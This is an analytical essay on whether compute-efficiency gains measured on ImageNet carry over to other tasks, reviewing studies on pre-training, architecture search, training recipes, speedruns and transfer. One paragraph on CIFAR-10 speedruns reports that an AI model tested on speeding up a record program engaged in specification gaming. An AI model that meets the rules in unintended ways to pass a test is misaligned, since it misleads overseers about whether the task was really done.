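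He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, tested how much pre-training saves. They trained two versions of Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector, one starting from ImageNet weights and the other from random weights. Both were trained on 118,000 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. They measured performance by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds objects and boxes them accurately.

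After 180,000 training steps, a typical length for fine-tuning, the pre-trained detector scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the detector trained from scratch had caught up, scoring 41.3 against 41.1. The comparison probably didn't favour the detector trained from scratch, because it used the standard Mask R-CNN settings, which suited pre-trained detectors.

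Pre-training reduced compute by about a factor of three if only the work on COCO is counted, but saved almost nothing if the pre-training itself is also counted. Pre-training for 100 epochs processes about 6.4 trillion pixels and fine-tuning another 3 trillion, compared with 9.1 trillion for the long run from scratch. Pixels are only a rough guide to the number of operations, but He and colleagues also concluded that training from scratch catches up after using about as much compute as pre-training and fine-tuning combined.

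Pre-training seemed necessary partly because of a technical obstacle. Detectors work with large pictures, so only a few fit into a chip's memory at once, and ordinary batch normalisation works badly with so few. A pre-trained network can avoid this problem by keeping the averages it learned on ImageNet. When He and colleagues used other forms of normalisation, training from scratch worked with the rest of the design unchanged.

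The result also depended on how much COCO data the detectors had:

| COCO training pictures | Score from scratch | Score with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 9.9 |

With 10,000 pictures, the detector trained from scratch still caught up with the pre-trained one, but took 220,000 steps instead of 60,000. With 1,000, it fitted its training pictures just as well as the pre-trained one but did much worse on new ones, even after He and colleagues had tuned its settings separately. When data is this scarce, the main benefit of pre-training is that it makes up for the missing data, which a comparison of compute alone leaves out.

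*Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) found something similar for a newer kind of network. Pre-trained detectors typically needed about 100 epochs on COCO and those with random weights about 400, so pre-training made this stage roughly four times faster. But detectors pre-trained on ImageNet's labels ended up scoring lower than those trained from scratch.

### When pre-training stops helping

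Danny Hernandez, who led the work on the 44-fold figure, later studied transfer in language models. For *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues trained some models on Python code from scratch and others on ordinary text and then on Python. They defined the "effective data transferred" as the extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to predict code equally well without first training on text.

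In one example, a model with 40 million weights pre-trained on text and then learned from 300,000 characters of Python. The pre-training was worth about 1,000 times that much extra Python. Across many sizes of model and dataset, the results followed the formula

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters, and N is the number of weights. The fit is approximate. For the example above, it gives a factor of about 475 instead of 1,000.

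Because the exponent on D_F is small, the relative benefit shrinks quickly as the amount of Python grows. Ten times more Python raises the effective data transferred by a factor of only 1.5, so the ratio of transferred data to real Python falls by a factor of 6.6. The formula applies only when Python is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as less than a tenth of the amount that would bring a model within about 1% of its best possible performance.

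When there was plenty of Python to train on, pre-training left small models worse than models trained from scratch. Even 10 or 100 times as much Python as the pre-trained models should have needed didn't close the gap. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the old weights seemed to have become hard to change. They hadn't tuned the fine-tuning settings and left open whether better ones would fix the problem. They also thought large models might behave differently.

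The compute saving also disappeared as the dataset grew. With 300 million characters of Python, pre-trained models did better than models trained from scratch with the same compute. With 10 billion characters, the best results for a given amount of compute were similar with or without pre-training. Neither comparison counted the compute used for pre-training. Hernandez and colleagues considered this omission reasonable for anyone using an existing model.

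More pre-training doesn't necessarily remove the limit. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a curve that includes a "transfer gap", which describes how much pre-training could help on a given task with unlimited pre-training data. Two tasks can therefore gain different amounts from the same weights, however much compute went into those weights, so a saving from transfer on one task is weak evidence about the saving on another.

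### Why a warm start can be worse than a fresh one

The critic mentioned starting from AlexNet's weights as a milder version of copying them. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that starting from trained weights can save time but often lowers the final accuracy, even when the new training pictures resemble the old ones.

They split a set of training pictures in half at random. One network trained on the first half until it stopped improving and then on all the pictures. Another started with random weights and trained on all the pictures from the beginning. For an 18-layer ResNet with the Adam optimiser, a common method of adjusting weights, the accuracies on new pictures were:

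| Dataset | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 classes) | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The loss was large on two of the datasets and negligible on the third. Both networks fitted their training pictures equally well, so the problem appeared only on new pictures. Ash and Adams used no distorted copies of the pictures and no learning-rate schedule, which partly explains why the accuracies are so far below the usual ones for these datasets.

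They then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size, the number of pictures the network processes before each adjustment. Some warm-started networks did match the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, even without counting the first stage. Their final weights had little in common with their starting weights, so training had in effect discarded the earlier solution.

Ash and Adams found a simple remedy called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they multiplied every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and added a little random noise. In one test, which added 1,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures each round, multiplying the weights by 0.6 gave the same accuracy as starting afresh each time, and training was much faster. They suggest this works because it evens out the influence of old and new pictures. In an ordinary warm start, the new pictures cause much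 larger adjustments than the old ones.

Researchers have since found other remedies. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025), a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles reduced the damage. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), another way of shrinking the weights beat shrink and perturb on a VGG-16 network. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that most such experiments change the data abruptly, and finds that the problem is smaller when the change is gradual.

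Similar remedies help with transfer learning. Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026), in *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, reset selected weights in networks trained on ImageNet before fine-tuning the networks on other images. The networks learned faster and became more accurate on several datasets, so keeping all the pretrained weights is not always the fastest way to learn a new task.

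These results complicate the critic's argument but don't refute it, because they concern final accuracy, and a warm-started network may still reach an easy target sooner. A network whose starting weights give 79% top-5 accuracy has already reached AlexNet's level. Hernandez and Brown didn't allow such a start, so the strongest form of the objection to their figure must rest on reused knowledge.

### What did the architecture search cost?

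EfficientNet-b0, the last network in the 44-fold comparison, is the clearest case, because its layout came from an architecture search. The best guide to how much compute that search used is *MnasNet* (2018), an earlier Google project whose set of possible layouts Tan and Le reused. The MnasNet search trained about 8,000 networks for five epochs each, or about 40,000 epochs in all, which took 4.5 days on 64 of Google's TPU devices.

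EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet's accuracy after only four epochs of training, using 44 times less compute than AlexNet's training did. If the search that produced it was as large as MnasNet's, and the average candidate used as many operations per picture as EfficientNet-b0, the search took about 10,000 times as much compute as those four epochs. Running the search only to reach AlexNet's accuracy once would therefore have taken about 225 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

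The search saves more compute than it used if enough people train the model it found. It takes about 230 training runs to offset the search if each run replaces training AlexNet. Against ShuffleNet v2, the previous record holder, the figure is about 12,600 because EfficientNet-b0 saves much less on each run. These numbers depend on the assumed size of the search, but even a search a tenth as large would take over 1,000 runs to offset against ShuffleNet v2.

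Counting all of the search's compute against this one use would be unfair, because EfficientNet-b0 also takes little compute to run, and Tan and Le enlarged it into a family of seven more accurate networks. The comparison also leaves out AlexNet's trial runs. Hernandez and Brown measured only the final training run, not the total compute used in development, and they list this among their main limitations. They note that some new methods reduce the compute needed for development by letting a network train well under a wider range of settings, but they don't estimate whether such savings outweigh the compute used by architecture searches.

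The search also began close to a known solution, which is much what the critic meant by working down from one. The MnasNet program could combine layers in about 10 trillion ways, but it set the number of layers and their widths by adjusting MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network. Each block could have at most one layer more or fewer, and each layer could be up to 25% wider or narrower.

He also thought that researchers in architecture search had fitted their methods to a few particular problems. *MnasNet* gives him some support. Its designers searched directly on ImageNet because smaller stand-ins such as CIFAR-10 didn't work when a network's speed on a phone also mattered. But they scored the candidates on 50,000 pictures taken from the training set, so the search didn't use the usual test pictures. They also tried one of the networks on COCO, where it nearly matched a standard detector, SSD300,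 with 42 times fewer operations per picture. That figure measures the saving in running the network, not how much compute the design saves in training on COCO.

Automated search affects only the last step of OpenAI's series. Without EfficientNet-b0, the saving falls from 44-fold to 25-fold, the figure for ShuffleNet v2, so most of the measured saving doesn't depend on automated search. People designed ShuffleNet v2 by hand, though, so its saving still includes the benefit of their experience with ImageNet.

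### Old networks with new recipes

Reused knowledge also includes training recipes. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) isolated their effect by keeping ResNet-50's design and training it with methods from the six years since its introduction, including a different optimiser, a new training objective and training images made by blending two pictures. PyTorch's standard version reaches 76.1% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. With the new recipes, the same network reached 78.1% after 100 epochs, 79.8% after 300 and 80.4% after 600.

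The 100-epoch recipe improved accuracy while reducing compute. It trained on pictures 160 pixels wide instead of 224, so each picture took about half as many operations, and training took roughly 57% as much compute as the standard 90 epochs. The 600-epoch recipe used nearly seven times the standard amount, so much of its extra accuracy came from longer training. But the old recipe couldn't have benefited from that extra training, since Beyer's team had found that 900 epochs gave ResNet-50 no gain.

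This is good evidence that later knowledge can make an old network look much better. It also shows how strongly a comparison of designs depends on the recipe. Wightman and colleagues applied the recipes tuned for ResNet-50 to other networks without adjusting them:

| Network | Earlier published accuracy | New 100-epoch recipe | New 600-epoch recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.2% | 71.5% |
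| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 80.6% | 82.0% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 77.0% |
| ViT-S (a small vision transformer) | 79.8% | 73.8% | 80.6% |

With the earlier recipes, EfficientNet-b0 was one point more accurate than ResNet-50. When both used the new 600-epoch recipe, ResNet-50 was more than three points more accurate, though EfficientNet-b0 used about a tenth as many operations per picture. The team also tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for a vision transformer of similar size. When both networks used the same recipe, the one it was tuned for was more accurate.

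The 44-fold figure has the same weakness, because EfficientNet-b0 had its own tuned training recipe while AlexNet kept its old learning-rate schedule. To measure how much of the saving came from network design alone, one would have to tune the training of both networks equally well to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

Chance and overfitting can't explain most of the gain on ImageNet. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the 300-epoch recipe 100 times, changing only the random choices, and its accuracy stayed between 79.5% and 80.0%. They also fine-tuned the ImageNet-trained networks on five other image datasets, but didn't test whether the recipes save compute when training from scratch on another dataset. With fine-tuning, the 600-epoch recipe's gain shrank from 4.3 points on ImageNet to between 0 and 0.7 on the other datasets. The low-compute 100-epoch recipe did worse than the standard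 one on three of the five.

### Speed records on small pictures

The training competitions show reused knowledge most openly, since each entrant can build on the previous winner's program. The longest-running contest uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. The aim is to reach 94% accuracy as fast as possible, a target that Stanford's DAWNBench competition adopted in 2017. The times below are for a single A100 chip:

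| Program | Seconds to 94% |
|---|---|
| David Page's program (2019) | 10.4 |
| tysam-code's program (2023) | 6.3 |
| Airbench (2024) | 3.29 |
| Airbench with the Muon optimiser | 2.59 |
| Hiverge's program | 1.98 |

The record time fell by a factor of about five, although the first entry is converted from a time on an older chip. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes the third program in detail. Jordan took the network, its starting weights and its optimiser from the 2023 record holder, with some changes, and several other tricks from Page. He attributes only about the last 10% of his speedup over earlier work to a new idea.

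Jordan started from a conventional recipe that needed 45 epochs and reduced this to 9.9 through a series of changes. The most important was to set the network's first layer from simple statistics of the training pictures, which cut the total to 21 epochs. Programs usually mirror pictures at random in every epoch, so a network often trains on the same version of a picture several times in a row. Jordan's new idea was to alternate between the original and its mirror image.

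The proportional saving from a trick depends on the recipe it is added to. One trick, choosing better starting weights for the later layers, saved 3 epochs (14%) when Jordan added it to a recipe that needed 21. It saved 2.9 epochs (23%) in the final recipe, which needs 12.8 without it. Multiplying the proportional gains from separate experiments could therefore give a total that is quite wrong.

Some of the speed comes from sources other than better training. Jordan cut 14% off the time by compiling the program to use the chip more fully, which leaves the number of operations unchanged. His program also averages its answers over six shifted or mirrored versions of each test picture. Without any averaging, it scores 93.2% and misses the target, so part of the work has moved from training to testing.

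Jordan reports in *CIFAR-10 Airbench* that his program reaches 96% accuracy in 27 seconds, while standard training of an 18-layer ResNet takes seven minutes. That is a 15-fold saving in time but only a 10-fold saving in operations. The improvement since 2011 is larger. That year's best method used 26 times as many operations to reach 80.5% on CIFAR-10 as Airbench needs to reach 94%.

Jordan had developed these programs solely for speed on CIFAR-10, but he also tested the slower, more accurate version on three other sets of small pictures. He changed no settings except to turn off mirroring for the pictures of house numbers. The program beat the published accuracies of an 18-layer ResNet on all three sets, although the ResNet takes 5 to 10 times longer to train. Jordan concedes that the ResNet would probably have won if it had also averaged its answers over several versions of each test picture.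 Even so, the test is some evidence that such speedups can be useful outside the benchmark that produced them.

He also tried alternating flips on ImageNet. They gave a training speedup of more than 25% with light cropping of the training pictures. With heavy cropping, which many ImageNet recipes use, neither alternating flips nor mirroring itself made a clear difference.

In 2026, the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* described a test in which three AI models tried to speed up the record CIFAR-10 program. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 couldn't improve on Hiverge's 1.98 seconds, so the evaluators let them start from Jordan's 2.59-second program instead. According to the title, Claude Fable 5 was the best of the three, but also at specification gaming, which means meeting the stated rules in an unintended way. All three models started with a working solution,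 so the test measures how well they refine one and gives little evidence of how well they would find the first.

The best-known speed record on ImageNet owes much to the number of chips. NVIDIA reports that a team from fast.ai and a US defence agency trained a network to 93% accuracy in 18 minutes on 128 chips, or about 38 chip-hours. We can't tell from the time alone how many operations the team saved or whether the same methods would speed up training on other pictures.

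Muon, the optimiser behind the 2.59-second record, has spread much further. *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (Simons Foundation, 2026) traces it to a contest to train a small language model quickly. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that it improved the speed record for matching the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 1.35. The AI company behind the Kimi models has since used it to train much larger language models. Muon helped with both small pictures and text, so its gains can't come only from knowledge of one dataset. But Muon is an exception. Michael Crawshaw, a researcher quoted by the Simons Foundation, calls the many earlier attempts to replace Adam a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses".

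## Do methods improved on ImageNet save compute on fresh problems?

The LessWrong critic's claim that speedups on solved tasks don't generalise is about compute. To test it, someone would have to pick a task for which neither AlexNet nor a 2019 network had been tuned, train both from scratch with equal care, and count the operations each needed to reach the same score. If the critic is right, the saving would be well below 44-fold. None of the studies discussed here repeats the 44-fold measurement on such a task. Most compare the accuracy of finished networks, often ones that started from ImageNet weights.

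Accuracy is only an indirect guide to compute. A new network that is no more accurate than an old one may still be a large improvement if it needs a tenth as many operations, and a more accurate network may simply be bigger. Some results that look bad for ImageNet research look better when we count operations.

### Photographs from the web

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 other sets of pictures, including food, birds, cars, aircraft and textures. The networks' top-1 accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The table shows how closely it tracked their average accuracy on the other sets, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none:

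| How the networks learned the new task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet weights kept fixed, with a simple classifier trained on top | 0.99 |
| All weights fine-tuned from ImageNet | 0.96 |
| Trained from scratch, all 12 sets | 0.55 |
| Trained from scratch, 7 sets with under 10,000 pictures | 0.29 |
| Trained from scratch, 5 larger sets | 0.86 |

The results for networks trained from scratch are the closest to OpenAI's measurement, which also started every network from random weights. Designs that did well on ImageNet usually did well on other datasets with many images, but on datasets with few images the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that, in a broad sense, computer vision had not overfitted to ImageNet. However, the networks differed a lot in size, so part of the correlation may only show that bigger networks do better on most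 tasks.

Some improvements did not carry over to other datasets. Four training choices that were standard for one family of networks, Inception, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point. With the weights kept fixed, the same choices lowered accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning made the effect much smaller.

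Kornblith and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned Inception v4 got close to its best result in 1,151 training steps on average, compared with 19,531 from scratch, a 17-fold saving. This saving comes from reusing weights rather than from better methods, and it excludes the compute used for pre-training. On the cars and aircraft datasets, reusing weights hardly improved final accuracy (93.3% compared with 92.7% from scratch for cars), while better designs still helped.

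### Camera traps, cells and satellites

All 12 of those picture sets came from the web, as ImageNet did. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, therefore chose six sets that experts had assembled for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each, with extensive tuning. Five of the networks are shown here, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

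| Task | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ShuffleNet v2 | EfficientNet-b0 | EfficientNet-b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (top-1) | 56.5 | 73.4 | 69.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Animals in camera traps | 63.6 | 75.9 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 73.5 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 88.4 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| Proteins in cells | 38.5 | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| Melanoma | 92.8 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 82.6 | 88.5 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
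| Land use from satellites | 97.9 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.7 |

Most of the gain came early. VGG-16, a 2014 design tested here with batch normalisation added, beat AlexNet on all six tasks. EfficientNet-b4 scored ten points higher than VGG-16 on ImageNet but slightly lower on four of the six tasks. Among the 14 networks above 70% on ImageNet, each additional ImageNet point was associated with 0.29 points on the protein task, 0.11 on the camera-trap task and 0.05 or less on the others.

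The eye disease scores had more room to rise than the satellite scores, which were already near the maximum. The winner of the public competition on the eye disease task scored 0.936. Fang and colleagues got 0.896 from a ResNet-50 and 0.890 from the larger ResNet-152, after adding more data, larger images and stronger distortions of the training images. The distortions alone added about 0.03. On this task, how people trained a network mattered more than which ImageNet design they picked.

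The same scores look better for ImageNet research when treated as evidence about compute. ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0, both record holders in OpenAI's comparison, beat AlexNet on all six tasks. AlexNet needs 5.5 times as many operations per picture as ShuffleNet v2. If both trained for the same number of epochs, ShuffleNet v2 got a better result with that much less compute, and it probably passed AlexNet's score well before training ended.

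Accuracies have been flat since VGG-16, but a newer network can achieve similar accuracy on most of these tasks with less compute. VGG-16 uses about 15 billion operations per picture, roughly 40 times as many as EfficientNet-b0. EfficientNet-b0 was still more accurate on the proteins, within a point on four other tasks, and five points behind on the camera traps. These comparisons are not a clean test of fresh problems, because every network started with ImageNet weights, which may have helped the newer designs more.

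### Medical images

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared standard ImageNet networks with much smaller ones on photographs of the retina. Each network's score was the chance that it ranked a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, so guessing would give 50%. Trained from scratch, ResNet-50 scored 96.4% and a network with about a twentieth as many weights scored 95.8%, though their top-5 accuracies on ImageNet were about 92% and 73.5%.

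With only 5,000 training images, one of the small networks beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, 93.6% to 92.2%. The study suggests that a large ImageNet design adds little on retinal images. But all the small networks used batch normalisation, one of the techniques that Hernandez and Brown credit for the 44-fold saving, so we can't tell from the study whether batch normalisation saves compute on these images.

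In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) found no relationship between networks' accuracy on ImageNet and their performance on chest X-rays. They trained 16 networks on a collection of 224,316 X-rays. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the networks, was 0.08 when they were trained from scratch and 0.06 with pre-training. Ke and colleagues suspected that architecture search had overfitted to ImageNet, because networks designed partly by search, such as EfficientNet and MobileNet, typically did worse than older hand-designed ones.

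Their evidence for this is stronger without pre-training, where Inception v3 scored 0.866 and MobileNetV2 scored 0.814. With pre-training, all 16 networks scored between 0.853 and 0.866, with overlapping margins of error, and EfficientNets had both the highest and the lowest scores. All the networks trained for three epochs with the same settings, which may have suited some designs better than others.

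With pre-training on ImageNet, EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 both scored 0.859, although EfficientNet-b0 needs about a tenth as many operations on pictures of the same size. Without pre-training, EfficientNet-b0 fell to about 0.836, while ResNet-50 did about as well as before. This is some of the best support for the critic in these studies, because EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 only when it could reuse what it had learned on ImageNet. Longer training might have closed the gap.

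It is still unclear whether ImageNet weights help with medical images in general. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) calls the results inconsistent and says the weights are an especially poor fit for grey-scale images.

### Rankings at equal compute

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, removed the effect of network size. They drew 500 designs at random, all using 360 to 400 million operations per picture, and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. If good design were universal, the same networks would do well everywhere. The rank correlations with ImageNet varied enormously:

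| Dataset | Classes | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with a cut-down ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.51 |

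On the power-line and natural-scene datasets, the designs that did best on ImageNet tended to do badly. Tuggener and colleagues concluded that for such datasets, choosing a design by its ImageNet accuracy is worse than choosing at random. The best ImageNet designs were at least ten blocks deep, while the best designs for power lines, natural scenes and CIFAR-100 were shallower.

The last column shows that much of the mismatch comes from ImageNet's unusually large number of classes. When Tuggener and colleagues reduced ImageNet to roughly as many classes as the other dataset had, the average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.51 and no correlation was negative. A researcher with a two-class problem could therefore get a better guide from ImageNet by dropping most of its classes.

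This is good evidence that fine details of a design don't carry over reliably. It is weaker evidence about the main inventions of the period, because all 500 designs were built from residual blocks, one of the biggest of those inventions. Rank correlations also don't measure how much the choice of design matters. On the concrete images, every design got at most 0.5% wrong, so their order hardly mattered. The training was also basic, with only ten epochs on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues note that the correlations were higher when Tuggener's team fine-tuned from ImageNet weights.

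### Architecture search against chance

The critic also said that the best architecture search methods were no better than random choice and often worse. He linked to two 2019 papers, which use "random" in different senses.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, compared each search method with a single design drawn at random from the same set of possible designs, and repeated this ten times. The tasks were CIFAR-10 and predicting words in a collection of English text, where a lower score (perplexity) is better:

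| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 96.79% | 59.88 |
| DARTS | 96.62% | 60.61 |
| NAO | 96.86% | 61.99 |
| Random design | 96.44% | 60.13 |

On text, none of the three methods was clearly better than a random design, and NAO was worse. On CIFAR-10, all three were better on average, and the differences for ENAS and NAO were statistically significant but under half a point. "No better than random" is roughly right, but "often worse" is too strong and better fits an earlier version of the paper. A September summary by the research group Vitalab (2019) reports that the random policy outperformed the search methods on average, while the final version of the paper, from November, reports that they perform similarly.

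Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested a stronger form of random search, which tried many designs, stopped the unpromising ones early and kept the best. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS still did better, though by less than earlier comparisons had implied. They also examined 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, which supports the critic's complaint about reliability.

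Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) ran the widest test in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, trying eight search methods on five image datasets. The methods beat the average random design in 27 of 40 cases, but the average improvement was only 0.14%. They won seven of eight cases on CIFAR-10, where their designers had tuned them, and 20 of 32 on the other datasets. Changing the training recipe moved accuracy by over three points, far more than searching did.

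Random designs did so well because people had already narrowed the options to good ones. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from one popular set of options on CIFAR-10, and all scored between 96.2% and 97.6%. This supports the critic's argument about hindsight, since the accuracy came mostly from the human knowledge built into the options and little came from the search.

Random search doesn't always do this well. On NASBench-101, a large table of designs with known accuracies, *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) found that random search reached 93.66% on average even after training 2,000 networks, while the best design reached 94.18%. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) cites results on both sides and recommends random search as a baseline. In *Evolutionary Neural Cascade Search across Supernetworks* (2022), whose experiments included ImageNet,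 an evolutionary search beat random search on the pictures used for choosing designs, but not by a significant margin on the test pictures. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) says random search often matches or beats more structured methods on a fixed budget, but its explanation is mainly about grid search, which tries evenly spaced settings.

The criticism applies only partly to EfficientNet-b0. Yu and colleagues blamed much of the search methods' poor performance on weight sharing, a shortcut in which all candidate designs use the same weights. Weight sharing distorted the ranking of the candidates, and without it the search methods beat random designs by a significant margin. The MnasNet search, whose set of layouts EfficientNet reused, trained each candidate separately.

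### Aftershocks and time series

The critic's aftershock example is accurate, but it has little to do with ImageNet. The network, by Phoebe DeVries and colleagues (2018), used changes in stress in the ground to predict where aftershocks would occur. It scored 0.85 on the same kind of ranking measure as the medical networks, while a traditional stress formula scored 0.58. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo got 0.85 from a logistic regression with two fitted numbers, compared with the network's 13,451. They got 0.86 using distance from the fault and how far the fault had slipped.

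The network's failure to beat a regression shows how impressive a new method can look beside a weak baseline, which was also a problem with early claims for architecture search. It doesn't show that designs from ImageNet research fail elsewhere, because the network was plain and used none of them. OpenAI's comparison has less of this problem because AlexNet was the best system of its day, although the comparison kept an old training schedule.

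He was more accurate about time series, where he saw little progress on almost any dataset. In the M4 forecasting competition of 2018, the entries that used only machine learning did worse than a simple average of standard statistical forecasts. The winner, Slawek Smyl, combined a statistical method with a neural network. Ailing Zeng and colleagues (2022) found that very simple linear models beat several specialised Transformers, a design that had greatly improved language processing, on nine forecasting datasets.

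But the claim of "little progress" is now out of date. N-BEATS, which Boris Oreshkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, forecast the M4 series about 3% more accurately than Smyl's winning entry. It is a deep stack of layers joined by residual links, so in this case an idea that had worked on ImageNet did help with forecasting. By 2024 Amazon's Chronos, trained on a large collection of series, could forecast new ones about as well as models trained specifically on them.

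### Techniques that spread

Residual connections are the best evidence that ImageNet research generalises. Kaiming He's team introduced them in its 2015 ImageNet entry, and the Transformer, published two years later for translation, puts one around every layer. The Transformer also uses layer normalisation, a relative of batch normalisation that works better for text. Nearly all large language models have kept both ideas in some form. In DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, replacing a plain convolutional network with a residual one raised playing strength by over 600 rating points, enough for the stronger player to win about 97% of games.

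None of these tasks involves photographs, and nobody had tuned residual connections for them in advance. Hernandez and Brown similarly argue that the main sources of the 44-fold saving are "relatively task-agnostic". The evidence for this is better for normalisation and residual connections, which have spread very widely, than for architecture search, whose designs seem to depend much more on the dataset.

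A technique can be useful elsewhere without saving as much compute there. Residual connections might cut compute tenfold on one task and twofold on another, and these examples wouldn't show the difference. Hernandez and Brown accept that the same techniques may bring only small gains on some tasks, such as certain kinds of reasoning. The critic's description of progress in vision as mostly tuning seems too dismissive of ideas that spread this far, but it is more convincing for the part of the saving that comes from particular layouts and training recipes.

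### Which problems get measured

Even if every method carried over perfectly, progress on image classification might have been unusually fast. Hernandez and Brown chose their tasks partly because people agreed that progress on them had been large. This makes sense for finding a trend to measure, but it makes their results a poor estimate of the average rate of progress. They expect similar rates on other tasks that meet the same conditions, and are less sure about tasks that don't.

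Katja Grace warned about this in 2013. She compared algorithmic and hardware progress over several decades in areas including chess, Go, physics simulation and mathematical optimisation. Gains from better algorithms were typically 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Hernandez and Brown report that she suggested treating these figures as optimistic, because fast-moving problems attract attention, problems with good measures probably improve faster, and people who report progress may have reasons to make it look large.

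An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that over some period efficiency rises 50-fold on half of all problems and twofold on the other half. The typical gain (the geometric mean) is then tenfold. If researchers publish measurements for 80% of the fast problems and 20% of the slow ones, the typical published gain is about 26-fold. The published record then overstates the typical gain by a factor of 2.6, even though every measurement is correct.

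Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson (2021) reduced this bias in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* by starting from textbooks. They traced 113 families of algorithms, where a family is the known ways of solving one problem, such as sorting a list. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them. Because the families differ so much, their average improvement describes hardly any individual problem well.

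These are classical algorithms with provable running times, so the proportions needn't apply to machine learning. A lack of improvement can also mean that the best possible solution has already been found. Methods for sorting by comparing items, for example, reached their theoretical limit decades ago, apart from constant factors. The critic allowed that further progress on time series may also be impossible.

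The selection effect matters when someone uses the 44-fold figure as a typical rate for AI. It doesn't affect the figure itself, which measures one task. Hernandez and Brown suggest that an ideal measure would cover the questions people consider most important, whether or not anyone is making progress on them.

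## Do savings measured on language models mislead in the same way?

Savings measured on language models can also mislead, but sometimes in the opposite direction. A method that helps only in large training runs adds little or nothing to the savings measured at AlexNet's accuracy. Estimates for language models usually draw on training runs that grow over time, so the same method can seem to improve every year even if nobody changes it. Much of what people call algorithmic progress in language models may also come from better training text.

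### From pictures to text

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, adapted the method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for images. From 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is half of OpenAI's 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy. They fitted a scaling law with extra terms for time:

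loss = E + A × N^(−α) × e^(−gt) + B × D^(−β) × e^(−ht)

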